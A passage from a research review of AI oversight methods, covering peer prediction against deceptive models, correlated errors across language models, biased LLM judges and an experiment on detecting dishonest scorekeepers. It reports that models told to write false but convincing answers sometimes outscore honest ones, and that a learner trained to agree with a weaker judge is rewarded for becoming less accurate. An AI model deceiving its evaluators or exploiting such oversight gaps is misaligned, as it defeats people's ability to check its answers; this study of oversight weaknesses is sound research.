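With a seven-billion-parameter predictor, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones, whereas the juror comparison suggests that the scores should merely become uninformative. The best judge also predicted correctness better than the best predictor did, so peer prediction may be the worse choice when a large enough judge is available.

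Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing a predictor by testing candidates on a few tasks with known answers. That is sensible, but the method is meant for tasks without known answers, and the best predictor on easy tasks may not be the best on hard ones. Performance also varied by subject. Averaged over whole subject areas, scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

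The proportion of deceptive models in the group also matters. With a seven-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up half of a group of four. With a 0.36-billion-parameter predictor, honest models still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, but results were inconsistent when three of the four were.

Most of the deception in these experiments came from models instructed to write false but convincing answers. The researchers also tested the reading model that Wen and colleagues had trained on approval, which is closer to how misleading answers arise in practice, and again found that weaker predictors worked better. But that model had usually lacked the text it needed to find the right answer, so many of its errors may have been guesses rather than lies. Under the theorems, a model has no reason to avoid an error it believes.

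### How often models make the same mistake

Shared errors would matter less if they were rare. Measuring them takes some care, because two accurate models agree most of the time even if their mistakes are independent. Two models that are each right on 90 percent of questions will both be right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent by chance, so they match on 82 percent. A standard measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

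(observed match − match expected by chance) / (1 − match expected by chance)

If the two models actually match on 91 percent of questions, their error consistency is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Independent errors give 0 and identical errors give 1. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities that models assign to each option.

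Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if models picked at random among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, it was 42 percent compared with 13 percent. Random picking is a low baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met would agree more often than that.

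People seem to make more varied mistakes than models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. The human figure comes from earlier research that used different questions, so the comparison is rough.

Several measurements express the overlap as the number of independent votes a panel of model judges is worth. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine judges were tested on whether one sentence follows from another, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Their unanimous answers were right 91 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Their majority vote was right on 72 percent of items, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8 percent. Independent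 judges were predicted to reach 94 percent. But the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and people also disagreed on some of the items that all nine judges got wrong, so a few of those shared errors may be defensible readings.

Judges in newer panels show a similar overlap in their errors. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and the 21 judge set-ups in *SynthAVE* (2026) to about 2.6. The *SynthAVE* panel still did better than any of its members. Its errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a developer who wants a better panel should add a judge from a new family before adding another prompt for the same model.

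### Why pairwise figures can mislead

The counts of independent votes come from comparing judges two at a time, but pairwise comparisons don't determine how often a whole panel fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this for three or more models. For example, two panels of three models can fail at very different rates even if, in both panels, every model is wrong half the time and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, exactly as if they were independent.

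| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Three times in four, exactly one model is wrong; otherwise all three are | Three times in four, exactly two models are wrong; otherwise none is |
| All three wrong | 25% | 0% |
| Majority right | 75% | 25% |

Chen therefore counted how often all 67 models, which ranged from small ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same problem. This happened on 5.2 percent of the mathematics problems, more than twice the rate implied by the models' pairwise correlations. The estimate rests on only 17 problems out of 330, and a problem with a wrong answer key would count as one that every model missed. On a set of graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options, the rate was 12.7 percent.

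A panel that can only choose among its members' answers must be wrong when all of them are wrong. When at least one member is right, someone still has to identify which. Chen trained several systems on a smaller pool to pick the best model for each question, but they did almost no better than using the best single model for every question.

### Whether the overlap grows with capability

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Kim and colleagues also found that accurate models agreed more in their errors, even after accounting for shared developers and, where they had the data, shared designs.

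One possible reason that better models make more similar mistakes is that they get the easy questions right and miss mainly hard, ambiguous or wrongly marked ones, which other good models also miss. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably does not explain the trend. Faulty answer keys could still explain some of it.

Both of these studies used models that are now well over a year old. *FinGREAT* (2026) offers a more recent comparison, on a test that includes classifying passages from financial documents. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were equally accurate on 483 passages. At least one of them failed on 43 passages and both failed on 27, so each made 35 errors. Independent models with 35 errors each would be expected to share two or three. By the formula above, the two models' error consistency is about 0.75. For two smaller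 models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-12B, at least one failed on 100 passages and both failed on 58. Their error consistency is about 0.68 if they were also equally accurate.

The overlap therefore remains large at the frontier, although the difference between these pairs is too small to establish a trend. On all but two passages, at least one of the 44 models tested was right, so weaker models were sometimes right where both leaders failed. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) is a possible counter-example. On 62 tasks, the deviations of the two best models, a Claude and a Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, versus an average of 0.90 within a group of models that deviated more. But that work measured how far responses drifted, not whether answers were wrong.

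The overlap between two models' errors can rise while the number of errors they share falls, because better models make fewer errors in total. Fable and Astra were both wrong on only 5.6 percent of the passages. But Astra failed on 27 of the 35 passages Fable got wrong, so as a checker it would have had the right answer for only eight of them.

### Judges that prefer answers like their own

Shared errors also affect a single judge's marks. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others, models weaker than the judge appeared more accurate than they were, because their errors were marked correct whenever the judge had made the same ones. The method also understated the accuracy of stronger models, which got no credit for correctly answering questions the judge had got wrong.

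Training a learner on marks for agreeing with a weaker judge would reward it for becoming less accurate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the learner answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and the judge answers 70 correctly. They agree on 68 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so the learner earns 73 marks. If it gave the judge's answer to every question, it would earn all 100 marks, but its accuracy would fall to 70 percent.

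Judges that read an answer and decide whether it is right may be less rigid than this, but they also tend to favor models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark free-text answers by 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51 percent against 41). Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher marks, even after controlling for accuracy. Using a different model as the judge does not remove the bias if the two models are similar.

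A weaker evaluator can be more useful when its mistakes differ from those of the model it supervises. In another experiment by Goel and colleagues, models with seven to nine billion parameters learned from labels written by models with one to three billion. The larger models improved most on tasks where their mistakes had differed most from their supervisor's, and on average they ended up more accurate than their supervisors. But the supervisors had first trained on correct answers for the same tasks, which a developer would not have for work that nobody can check.

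### One verified fact, used unevenly

Comparing models with one another cannot expose an error they all share, so the developer eventually needs a fact established independently of the models. Nik Khah's scorekeeper game provided a verified record that establishes whether a scorekeeper reports results honestly. The models were much better at using this record to identify dishonest scorekeepers than to recognize honest ones.

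| Model | Caught a dishonest scorekeeper | Accused an honest one, nothing changed | Accused an honest one, payouts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93–94% | 16% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 38% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | over 99% | 26% | 48% |

False alarms are a serious problem if most reward channels work. Suppose 50 of 1,000 channels are corrupted, and a developer relies on a model with the 72B model's detection and false-alarm rates for the case where nothing changed. It would flag all 50 corrupted channels, but also 361 of the 950 working ones, so nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong. A learner that discarded or reversed the flagged channels would lose a lot of accurate feedback.

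The verdicts on honest scorekeepers also depended on details that should not matter. When nothing had changed, the 72B model cleared the scorekeeper 84 percent of the time if the record covered round 5 and 40 percent if it covered round 6. Its success rate ranged from 38 percent when the history read like meeting minutes to 81 percent when it read like sports commentary. The Llama model was more sensitive to which letter stood for "honest".

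Stating the answer in the prompt did not fully solve the problem. When told that the scorekeeper had not begun to lie, the Llama model still accused it of lying in 4 percent of the cases where nothing had changed. This rate rose to 29 percent when Nik Khah added a verified record that agreed with the scorekeeper's report. Reminding the models that payouts swapped about as often as scorekeepers became dishonest made almost no difference.

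This is a small experiment by one author, with 64 scenarios, about $13 of rented computing and three main models from 2024. The single-letter format probably hurt the models' performance, since the task is only to compare two numbers. A developer with records this simple could compare them with a few lines of code. A model is useful when the evidence is harder to compare, such as a long transcript and a summary of it, but a false accusation is then also harder for a person to notice.
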